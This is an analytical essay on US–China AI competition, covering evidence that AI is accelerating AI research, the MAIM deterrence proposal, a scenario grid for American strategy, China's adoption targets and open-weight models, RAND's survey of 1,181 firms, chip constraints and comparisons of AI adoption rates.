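Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR, in a review she took no part in, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

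Cotra then finds that if the speed-up leads to further speed-ups, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar conclusion but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that research could hit a bottleneck. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

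So far, METR has measured only one rough doubling of the pace. That fits continued acceleration and a one-time gain from a good new tool equally well. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of the trends it measures has slowed yet, but it lists several possible causes, including shortages of chips and electricity.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), law professors who reject the idea of an AI race in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, are more doubtful. They point out that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, give diminishing returns, because each equal step in performance requires multiplying the inputs. If every step needs ten times the inputs of the last, AI researchers have to find ever larger savings just to keep the pace steady. METR's estimate suggests they are managing this for now.

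If AI progress compounds, a country's lead in capability would grow even if its rival stayed the same number of months behind. Suppose the leader's progress doubles in speed every six months, and a rival follows the same path six months later. Over the four six-month periods in two years, the leader moves at one, two, four and then eight times today's pace, making 7.5 years of progress at today's rate. The rival moves at one, one, two and then four times today's pace, making four years of progress. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in what the models can do has grown from half a year of progress at today's rate to four years.

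If progress then levels off, the rival catches up within six months. Arbel and Tokson assume something similar when they argue that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. But the leader has a much larger advantage in the meantime, and the case for putting superintelligence first depends on what a country could do with that advantage.

### From a lead to dominance

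To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader has to turn better models into power that rivals cannot resist before those rivals catch up. Arbel and Tokson think the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They doubt that even very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power, because many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks that a cyberattack could reach.

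People who expect such an advantage reply that nobody can say what a far more intelligent system would invent. Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they oppose racing for it mainly because nobody knows how to make it safe.

The best-known analysis of the consequences is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They fear that a country that controlled an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that runs without people, could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. If the country lost control of the process, the result could be a catastrophe for everyone. Rivals would therefore have reason to fear a foreign project whether it succeeded or failed.

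Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could begin by spying on the project, then secretly spoil training runs, launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Expecting this, each government would hold back from an all-out push for dominance.

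*Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that superintelligence could decide the contest but advises against racing to monopolise it. It also describes the adoption of AI as a determining factor in national strength. Schmidt's work for the adoption side, including the essay against the fixation on AGI that he and Selina Xu published five months later, is therefore less of a reversal than it looks.

Deterrence by sabotage has serious problems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as an option worth considering, especially if there is good evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage is close. But sabotage would probably only slow a rival, not stop it permanently, and it could lead to war. If countries learned to protect their data centres from hackers and saboteurs, only missiles could still threaten them, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

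A state that threatens sabotage also needs to know when a project has become dangerous. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but its estimates of acceleration still ranged from almost none to nearly threefold. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less. The state might strike too early, or notice the acceleration only after it had become decisive.

### Was AGI really distant in 2025?

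Horowitz and Kahn wrote their essay against the AGI race in September 2025, weeks after GPT-5 disappointed many people. AI progress over the following year is a fairly direct test of their expectation that models would improve step by step.

METR measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the length of task that a model completes about half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that length was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about three hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours early in 2026. Mythos Preview followed with at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure and more than five times GPT-5's result about eight months earlier. Anthropic estimates that the length now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven.

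Progress on other measures had begun to speed up long before GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on Epoch's index nearly doubled in April 2024, around when companies turned to models that reason through a problem before answering. METR's baseline at Anthropic begins in March 2024, so the twofold speed-up it found is more or less in addition to the earlier one.

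Horowitz and Kahn's complaint about shallow reasoning is out of date. The best models of 2026 can find in two hours the cause of a failure that is crashing thousands of training jobs, which would take an engineer two or three days. That is a software task with a clear goal, and human thought includes more than such tasks. Models are still worst at choosing goals. Even so, a government can no longer plan on having many years before it must decide what to do about AGI.

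The rest of the adoption argument does not depend on that premise. AI still makes discoveries faster than organisations can put them to use. A project that used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software found more than ten thousand serious ones in its first weeks, and Anthropic reports that the hard part of cyber defence is now repairing flaws quickly enough. A country gains little from a model that finds flaws if its agencies and firms cannot install the repairs. Anthropic also expects major economic changes even if models never improve again, because most organisations have barely begun to use existing ones.

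The case for putting adoption first is weaker if AGI may be only a few years away, because spending on frontier AI now might secure a country a place in a contest it cannot enter later. If AGI is decades away, the same spending would bring very little for a long time.

### Leaks, short leads and physical limits

Whether a leading country could shut others out depends on how easily they can copy it. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks, so a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the basis of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and revealed little about how it worked. But the release showed that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek matched o1 with its R1 model four months later.

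Companies can also copy a model by training another one on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Spies could steal the models themselves. Arbel and Tokson think private data centres are easier targets than the classified sites that hold nuclear secrets.

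Most of these leaks start when a company publishes or sells something. Rivals cannot distil a model that only its makers can use, and a laboratory that hides a breakthrough does not show others that it is possible. Anthropic uses its strongest models internally before it releases them, and METR studied unreleased models as well as released ones. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying the material could "accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that some useful knowledge has not leaked. If research speeds up mainly inside laboratories, copying from public products will help rivals less than it did in 2024, though espionage and staff moving between companies would still spread knowledge.

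Arbel and Tokson note that the leaders in stealth aircraft, and in the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on huge investment, industrial capacity and practical know-how that engineers cannot learn from a paper. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different, because its advances spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers.

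However, the exceptions may cover more of AI than Arbel and Tokson allow. Training a frontier model takes enormous capital and many advanced chips, which are made with the kind of machine that has proved so hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson say that o1 moved the contest from chips to clever methods, where Chinese laboratories could compete. But if AI makes clever methods easy to find, computer time to test them may again be the scarce resource.

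*The AI Race Isn't Real* concedes that a lasting lead might come from chips, data centres and electricity. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, reported in January 2026 that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. Even so, he argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that neither country is likely to win outright. The American lead in models is narrow, and the best Chinese models are already almost as good for everyday work such as translation, summaries and routine code.

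Kahl expects what he calls "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American companies lead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models around the world and build AI into machines and factories. He thinks the Trump administration made this more likely in December 2025, when it allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. His forecast assumes that leading in models does not bring leadership everywhere else, which would no longer be true if AI became good enough to design robots and run factories better than people can.

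Physical limits both weaken and support the superintelligence-first argument. A shortage of chips or electricity would slow any runaway improvement, and so make a sudden decisive advantage less likely. The same shortage would protect whoever already had the most. On electricity China has the edge, since it builds power stations much faster than the United States. (Arbel and Tokson exaggerate when they write that China added more capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It added roughly a third as much.)

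### Three unknowns

In a January 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the US government, turned these disagreements into a planning tool. They ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for something bounded and uneven, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI. Two possible answers to each question give eight scenarios, and each calls for a different American strategy.

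| Superintelligence within reach? | Hard to copy? | China racing? | Suggested American strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Race, perhaps with a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project; the tightest chip controls; talks with China on keeping control of the systems |
| Yes | Yes | No | Guard the lead, slow down if safety requires it, share access with allies |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stay at the frontier, but put great effort into defences against AI-enabled attacks |
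| Yes | No | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, and compete with China in spreading AI and robots |
| No | Yes | Yes | A long contest in research, with fast adoption at home and abroad |
| No | Yes | No | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and industry, with attention to safety |
| No | No | Yes | A race to spread AI systems around the world, with public finance and some open models |
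| No | No | No | Treat AI like earlier technologies such as 5G, and compete on deployment |

Only one of the eight worlds justifies anything like an all-out sprint, because superintelligence alone is not enough reason for one. If others can copy a breakthrough quickly, being first gives a country a short period of safety, and that country needs secure computers and protection against biological weapons more than a monopoly. If China is not racing, the United States can go more slowly. In the worlds without superintelligence, use matters more than invention, though a strong research base still helps where copying is hard.

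Evidence from 2026 makes superintelligence look more likely than it did when the essay appeared. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that superintelligence is three to five years away if scaling laws continue to hold. It is less clear how hard superintelligence would be to copy. American and Chinese models are still only months apart, which suggests that copying is fairly easy, but that evidence comes from years when people did nearly all the research.

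Sullivan and Feldman advise planners to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then insure against the worlds where the United States has most to lose. A government that thinks a sprint for superintelligence is probably unnecessary might still pay for some protection against losing one. Some investments, such as those in chips, electricity, basic research and skilled people, are useful in almost every world in the table. Other policies, such as giving away model designs, are hard to undo and could be a bad mistake if copying would otherwise have been difficult.

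The three questions also affect one another, which is easy to miss when a grid separates the answers. Chip controls can make copying harder. China's choice depends partly on how close its leaders think superintelligence is, and Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached it first, China would start racing almost overnight. American planners therefore cannot assume China's present behaviour will continue, even if they read it correctly.

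## Do the United States and China follow different strategies?

Sullivan and Feldman's advice to American planners depends partly on whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI. The common view that America is chasing superintelligence while China spreads practical AI through its factories and hospitals is about half right. Beijing puts most of its political weight behind adoption, but several Chinese companies build models close to the frontier. In the United States, it is mainly companies that are chasing superintelligence, and the federal government's plan gives a great deal of space to adoption, infrastructure and exports.

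### China's targets for using AI

In August 2025 China's State Council, the national cabinet, launched the AI Plus initiative and told officials to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), the initiative made widespread adoption the central organising principle of China's AI development. Luong wrote it for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

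The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it did not define the rate, which could refer to people, firms or devices. Suppose that in 2027, 75 of every 100 phones in China have an AI assistant installed, but only 30 of the owners use it in a normal week. China has met its target if officials count phones, but is less than halfway there if they count users. People also replace their phones every few years, so a count of devices would rise even if nobody worked differently. Seow raised this problem about governments that decide for themselves what successful adoption means.

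The State Council set no penalty for missing either target. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, coordinates the work, and ministries and provinces write their own plans. The industry ministry's January 2026 plan for manufacturing calls for 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 showcase applications by 2027. These are easy to count, but officials could produce all 500 showcase applications without changing much in the average factory.

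Subsidies probably do more than the targets. Luong reports that the government helps to pay for access to AI models, and that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. But data centres in those regions were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity, so subsidies can also pay for capacity that goes unused.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues the push for adoption. Chan (2026) writes in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that one of its priorities is "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. Embodied AI is also a key target for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, above all in semiconductors. Better chips would help Chinese factories use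 AI and Chinese laboratories train larger models, so this part of the plan serves both strategies.

China's government can push the adoption of robots harder than most. Fulcrum's *The AI Robotics Revolution* points to the country's ageing population, its large manufacturing sector and a state with more tools of industrial policy than any government in a developed economy. The author thinks the Chinese state is also better able to press on when people are unhappy about losing jobs to robots. It does not always choose to. For example, it halted new licences for autonomous vehicles.

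### Open models and the two loops

Most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, which means they publish the numbers a model learns in training so that anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. Most of the best American models are closed, and customers pay to use them over the internet. Luong counts 337 Chinese open models by 2025, up from 32 in 2022, while the American total grew from 213 to 622. Chinese models are also cheap. In January 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (pieces of text) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both had the same score on a widely used index of model ability.

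Luong argues that this policy drives two feedback loops, one in software and one in the physical economy.

In software, a company publishes a model and other developers adapt it. Rival laboratories start from the published model instead of paying to train one from scratch, then publish their own improvements. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to improve a version of Alibaba's Qwen. By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models.

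In the physical economy, a factory adapts a small model to one task, such as spotting faulty parts. Cameras on the production line collect new data, engineers use the data to improve the model, and the better model handles harder tasks and produces more data. Small models connect the two loops because open releases make them cheap to build and factories use them. They need far less computing power than frontier models, so Luong thinks American chip controls slow China's frontier work but have little effect on its factories.

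The evidence for the software loop is fairly good, since downloads and variants are easy to count. But American firms can also download and adapt the same models, so China does not keep all the benefit. The evidence for the physical loop is weaker. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong that used AI inspection to cut its repair rate by 20%, which saved about $140,000 a year. But data on one product mostly helps with inspecting that product, and it is unclear how much it would improve a model for anything else. Chinese developers also have trouble sharing data. In 2025, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

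Luong's case depends on gains that compound, as does the argument that AI will speed up its own improvement. Anthropic can at least measure how much work AI does in its own laboratory, but nobody has comparable figures showing that each round of factory data makes the next round faster.

### How far the open models have spread

Open weights have made Chinese AI popular with developers abroad. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to about 300 models from many companies. In late 2024 American models handled 85 to 90% of the traffic among its seven most used models, and Chinese models handled almost none. By April 2026 the two countries were about level, according to 刘 (2026), in *美智库*, an abridged Chinese translation of a report by the American research institute RAND. But OpenRouter's users are unusually skilled and careful about cost, and its traffic excludes ordinary chatbots.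 A separate RAND analysis of worldwide web traffic found that the Chinese share rose from about 3% to 13%.

Price may explain the gap between those two results. Developers pay by the token, so a model that costs a quarter as much is attractive. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) point out in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* that most people who chat with an AI use a free version and never see the price. They also doubt that embassies much influence which chatbot people choose, although China started its AI diplomacy earlier and in more countries.

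American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and AP (2026) described Chinese AI as a hot new product in the United States. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy and that Beijing was spreading them to make other countries dependent. The committee chairmen compared this to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment American carriers bought for years before Washington paid billions to remove it.

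The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using its copy even if Alibaba stops making new versions, so it depends on China less than a phone company that needs Huawei's parts and repairs. It may still want Alibaba's next model, and the committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. The argument that Beijing planned this also leaves out commercial motives. Luong notes that Chinese consumers are reluctant to pay for software, and that a free model can make a new company known quickly. Some companies might well have given their models away without government encouragement. Chan adds that American companies have earned far more money by selling access.

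### What Washington planned

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", as quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, but the White House did not set a goal of building superintelligence. It wrote that the bottleneck was the "limited and slow adoption of AI", especially in large, established organisations. It blamed this on distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

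To speed up adoption, the White House proposed places where firms could try out AI, supervised by regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. It wanted the government's standards institute to bring together people in healthcare, energy and agriculture to agree on standards and measure how much AI raised productivity. Federal agencies were to give every employee whose work could benefit access to frontier language models, and to buy AI through a shared system. The plan also covered the armed forces. Horowitz and Kahn called for much the same two months later, although they presented it as a correction to thinking in Washington.

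The American plan has no equivalent of China's 70% target, so officials can neither claim to have met one by choosing a convenient definition nor be faulted for missing one. Federal agencies also have less influence over private firms than Beijing has over state-owned companies and provincial governments.

The administration also wanted foreigners to use American AI, which fits Sacks's idea of winning. On the day it published the plan, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American technology. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. The government can help the groups it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support.

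The American and Chinese approaches would give customers different things. A ministry in Kenya that bought an American package would get a working system with support, but would depend on its suppliers. If it downloaded a Chinese model instead, it would pay nothing for the model and could change it freely, but would have to find its own computers and engineers. The second option may be the only realistic one for countries with small budgets, unless American financing is generous.

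Chan credits the Action Plan with recognising that a lack of strong American open models makes it easier for Chinese ones to spread abroad. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have released some open models, but companies that earn money by selling access to models have little reason to give away their best. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends more support for American open models, incentives for permissive licences and changes to export controls. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, the House committee was still asking the government to "Build the American Alternative".

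Alliances may be an easier way for the United States to compete. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that only a coalition of countries can match China's scale. It also argues that China is vulnerable because it can profit from the products it builds around its models only if other countries let it sell to them. The firm proposes common standards for trusted networks, which would reserve a market large enough for allied companies to invest in.

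### What the companies spend

Washington's plan for adoption is modest beside what American companies spend on AI. Comparisons with Chinese spending vary widely depending on what they include. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives private AI investment in 2025 as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to 1. For spending on data centres and equipment, Luong cites estimates of at least $350 billion for four American companies in 2025 and less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, or about nine to one. But a Bank of America estimate put the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion, which would make the ratio less than four to one.

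The widest ratio probably exaggerates the gap, because figures for private investment leave out much of the money that comes from the Chinese state and from the profits of large companies. Even four to one is a big difference. American companies need many of the same data centres to serve customers, so the gap doesn't show that they care only about superintelligence. But the companies at the frontier say openly that they want to build much more powerful systems, and they can afford to try. The United States therefore has two strategies. The government talks about global dominance and plans for adoption and exports, while a handful of companies decide how fast to go at the frontier.

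### What 1,181 companies are building

Most claims about the two countries' strategies come from official plans or a few famous companies. According to *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026), RAND wanted better evidence on whether American AI had become too narrow while China diversified. RAND's August 2026 report, *AI Development in the United States and China*, covers companies that develop AI themselves.

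RAND's researchers began with 26,629 organisations that employed machine-learning engineers, published AI papers, held AI patents or appeared in rankings of models. They kept only profit-making companies with headquarters in the United States or China and direct evidence that they built their own AI, which left 743 American companies and 438 Chinese ones. AI search agents then gathered information on each company's products, methods and customers. To check the AI's answers, people classified 25 randomly chosen companies without seeing them, and the researchers kept only the categories where people and AI agreed more than 90% of the time.

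The number of AI firms depends heavily on the definition used. A Chinese state institute with a broader definition counted 13,725 American and 6,003 Chinese AI firms, according to Tong (2026) in *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says*.

About 19% of the companies RAND sampled in each country develop foundation models, the large general models that others can adapt, and the transformer is the most common design in both groups. The two groups differ in where they apply AI. Multiplying RAND's published percentages by the size of each national sample gives a rough number of companies. A company can appear in more than one row.

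| Field or product | US share | China share | US companies (approx.) | Chinese companies (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 61% | 26% | 453 | 114 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 208 | 74 |
| Scientific research | 10% | 5% | 74 | 22 |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 111 | 131 |
| Transport | 15% | 26% | 111 | 114 |
| Energy | 6% | 12% | 45 | 53 |
| Self-driving | 7% | 14% | 52 | 61 |
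| Humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 53 |

A far larger share of China's AI companies focus on industry, but the United States has nearly as many companies building AI for factories and transport. It also has a very large number of software and medical companies, which makes its industrial share smaller. China has several times as many companies only in humanoid robots.

Even there, China's achievements are easy to overrate. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, reports that the country made about 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. That was 12,800 machines, compared with 556,000 ordinary industrial robots, most of which stand in one place and do a single job. Humanoids in Chinese factories were still only half as efficient as people.

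Differences in industry may explain the pattern better than differences in strategy. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) suggests that companies in both countries apply AI where it is worth most to them. Doctors' and security analysts' time is expensive in the United States, while China has very large production lines, vehicle fleets and power grids. In the sample, 56.6% of the Chinese companies belong to a larger group, compared with 28.8% of the American ones. An AI team inside a carmaker or power company has that company as its first customer, which probably makes adoption easier.

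RAND's data comes mostly from English-language sources and from January and February 2026, and many Chinese state companies disclose little about their AI, so the Chinese numbers are minimums. RAND counts every company once, so OpenAI has no more weight than a start-up with thirty employees. It also left out companies that only install other people's models, so the data shows who builds AI for factories but not how many factories use it.

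### Does China want AGI too?

China could put a strong emphasis on adoption and still pursue AGI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued this in reply to essays by Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre. CSET agreed that America's focus on large language models was too narrow and that China was ahead in spreading AI through society, but it disputed that China had given up on AGI. In its view, Beijing pursues both adoption and AGI, and backs several routes to AGI, including large models like DeepSeek's, brain-inspired systems, combinations of AI with brain-computer interfaces, and embodied AI.

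Embodied AI could serve both strategies. Some leading Chinese scientists think it is the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI. They expect machines that act in the physical world to learn from a nearly limitless supply of data and to correct their mistakes by observing the results of their actions. If they are right, a warehouse robot is both an example of AI adoption and an experiment on the way to AGI, and it would be hard to infer Beijing's ultimate goal from the number of robots in China.

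RAND's findings support part of this. Chinese companies are far more active than American ones in robots and vehicles. In each country, 19% of companies use reinforcement learning, a method in which AI learns from rewards, but American companies use it mostly to improve language models, while Chinese companies use it mostly to control machines. However, RAND found no sign that Chinese companies use unconventional model designs more than American ones do, despite official support for brain-inspired computing. This is weak evidence against CSET's view, because RAND could not identify the design at 68% of the Chinese companies and left out the universities and state institutes where much of this research would happen.

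Good evidence supports CSET's claim that China has not abandoned AGI. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers have other goals, but acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching it. Their Chinese competitors are also not far from the frontier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model at cyber tasks and matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

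Beijing's own interest in AGI is less certain. CSET's short reply lists research programmes and scientists' opinions but gives no budgets, so it doesn't show whether the state spends more on reaching AGI or on spreading the use of existing AI. The clearest sign of Beijing's priorities is that it gave officials numerical targets for AI use but no known targets for AGI.

### Choice or a shortage of chips?

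China might be concentrating on adoption because it lacks the means to do much else. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's emphasis to both "industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus". According to Chan's testimony, Chinese companies compete to make models more efficient, get more people to use them and build AI into physical products, while the state tries to make the whole chip industry independent of the United States. Luong calls it an open question how much of China's emphasis on adoption comes from preference and how much from necessity.

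China is severely short of computing power. In November, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It estimated that the site had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and would stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's and use more power for the same work.

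Comparing two sites can mislead, since a country could have many medium-sized data centres instead of one huge one, but national production figures also show a large gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up, largely because export controls keep it from getting the best manufacturing equipment.

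The history suggests that China's interest in adoption predates its chip shortage. In 2017, five years before Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips, Beijing was already calling for AI in manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration, and for open platforms that companies could share. The shortage better explains China's emphasis on efficiency. Chan says that Chinese laboratories work on efficiency "largely out of necessity", for example by designing models that use only a fraction of their parts for each word.

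The shortage probably also explains why China's effort at the frontier is small. Chinese companies use foreign computing power when they can get it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese users can rent the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100 chips from foreign cloud services this year, which could grow to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But demand for chips does not by itself show an ambition to build superintelligence, because heavy use of AI at work also requires many chips.

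How Chinese companies use the extra 1.8 million chips' worth of computing power will be more informative. If most of it goes to serving customers, the emphasis on adoption is probably a real preference. If they put it into much larger training runs, the shortage was holding them back, and American planners who count on China staying out of the race would be relying on a limit that Chinese companies can get around by renting computing power.

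## Who uses AI more, and has it made economies stronger?

China has numerical targets for AI use and the United States does not, but by most counts a larger share of Americans use AI. China is ahead in using AI in factories. These comparisons are rough because the organisations that count AI users define AI use differently. The economic benefits are even harder to measure, and the best evidence comes from the United States and Europe.

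### Counting people

CNNIC, the state body that tracks internet use in China, counted 602 million users of generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text, images or other content on request) in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026), from the newsletter China Innovation Watch, compares this with 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64, a survey figure from *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), though both figures are now out of date.

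| | China, share of whole population | United States, share of ages 18 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 17.6% | 46.3% |
| Mid-2025 | 36.5% | 51.9% |
| Late 2025 | 42.8% | 55.9% |
| Mid-2026 | over 50% | 61.8% |

The Chinese figures for 2025 and 2026 come from CNNIC, as reported in Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025) and People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). The latest count is above 700 million people. The American figures come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026).

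The two columns have different denominators. CNNIC divides by China's whole population, while the American economists survey only working-age adults. China has roughly 900 million people aged 18 to 64. If four in five of its 602 million users were in that group, about 54% of working-age Chinese used generative AI in December 2025, almost the same as the American share. The four in five is a guess, but any plausible share would narrow the gap a great deal.

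The difference in how the surveys define a user has the opposite effect. CNNIC counts anyone who has used a generative AI product in the past six months. The American survey asks "Do you use Generative AI?", and a person who tried a chatbot once a few months earlier might well say no. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but we can be much more confident that it has narrowed, since China's share has nearly tripled on CNNIC's own measure.

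Microsoft's estimates show a wider gap. They put use at 15.4% of working-age people in China and 26.3% in the United States in November 2025, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. But Microsoft relies on data from its own products and probably misses much of the AI use in China, where S&P Global (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini are not allowed and the Chinese services Doubao and DeepSeek lead. Its method also gives low numbers for Americans. ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives Microsoft's American figure for the second quarter of 2026 as 33.0%, about half of what the survey found. That placed the United States 21st in the world, behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1% and Singapore at 64.3%.

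### Counting factories

China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, about five times as many as the United States, which had 393,700. China also has about four times as many people, so its lead per person is only about 25%. Robot counts are a poor measure of AI use because most industrial robots would work the same way without language models. The count is a better measure of how ready Chinese factories are for automation.

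Direct figures for AI use in Chinese industry conflict. The market research company IDC reported that 47.5% of industrial enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 9.6% in 2024. People's Daily reports that just over 30% of manufacturers above an official size threshold were using AI in June 2026. The two figures probably measure different things, since otherwise AI use would have fallen by about a third while the government was promoting it. China's planning agency was also already quoting IDC's 2025 figure in August of that year, so the figure dates from before the year ended.

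The lower figure still looks high beside American manufacturing. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) reports that a change in the Census Bureau's question raised the measured rate for manufacturers by 7.5 points, or 159%, which implies a rate of about 12% at the end of 2025. But that rate includes small firms, which the Chinese figure leaves out. Larger firms use AI more in both the American surveys that Allen compares by size, so some of the gap would disappear if both countries counted firms of the same sizes.

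Surveys that ask Chinese and American companies the same questions disagree about whether Chinese companies use AI more. CSIS collects two of them. In July 2024 the software company SAS found 83% of Chinese organisations using generative AI, against 65% of American ones. In March 2025 the consultancy McKinsey found practically no difference, with 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America.

### Why American firm surveys disagree

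The United States has unusually good data on AI in firms, but estimates of the share using it range from 17% to 78%. The Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation. Between 17% and 20% were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Over the same winter, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The U.S. figure was 78%, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

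Part of the difference comes from how survey questions are worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", which would include the bakery's advertisements, and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

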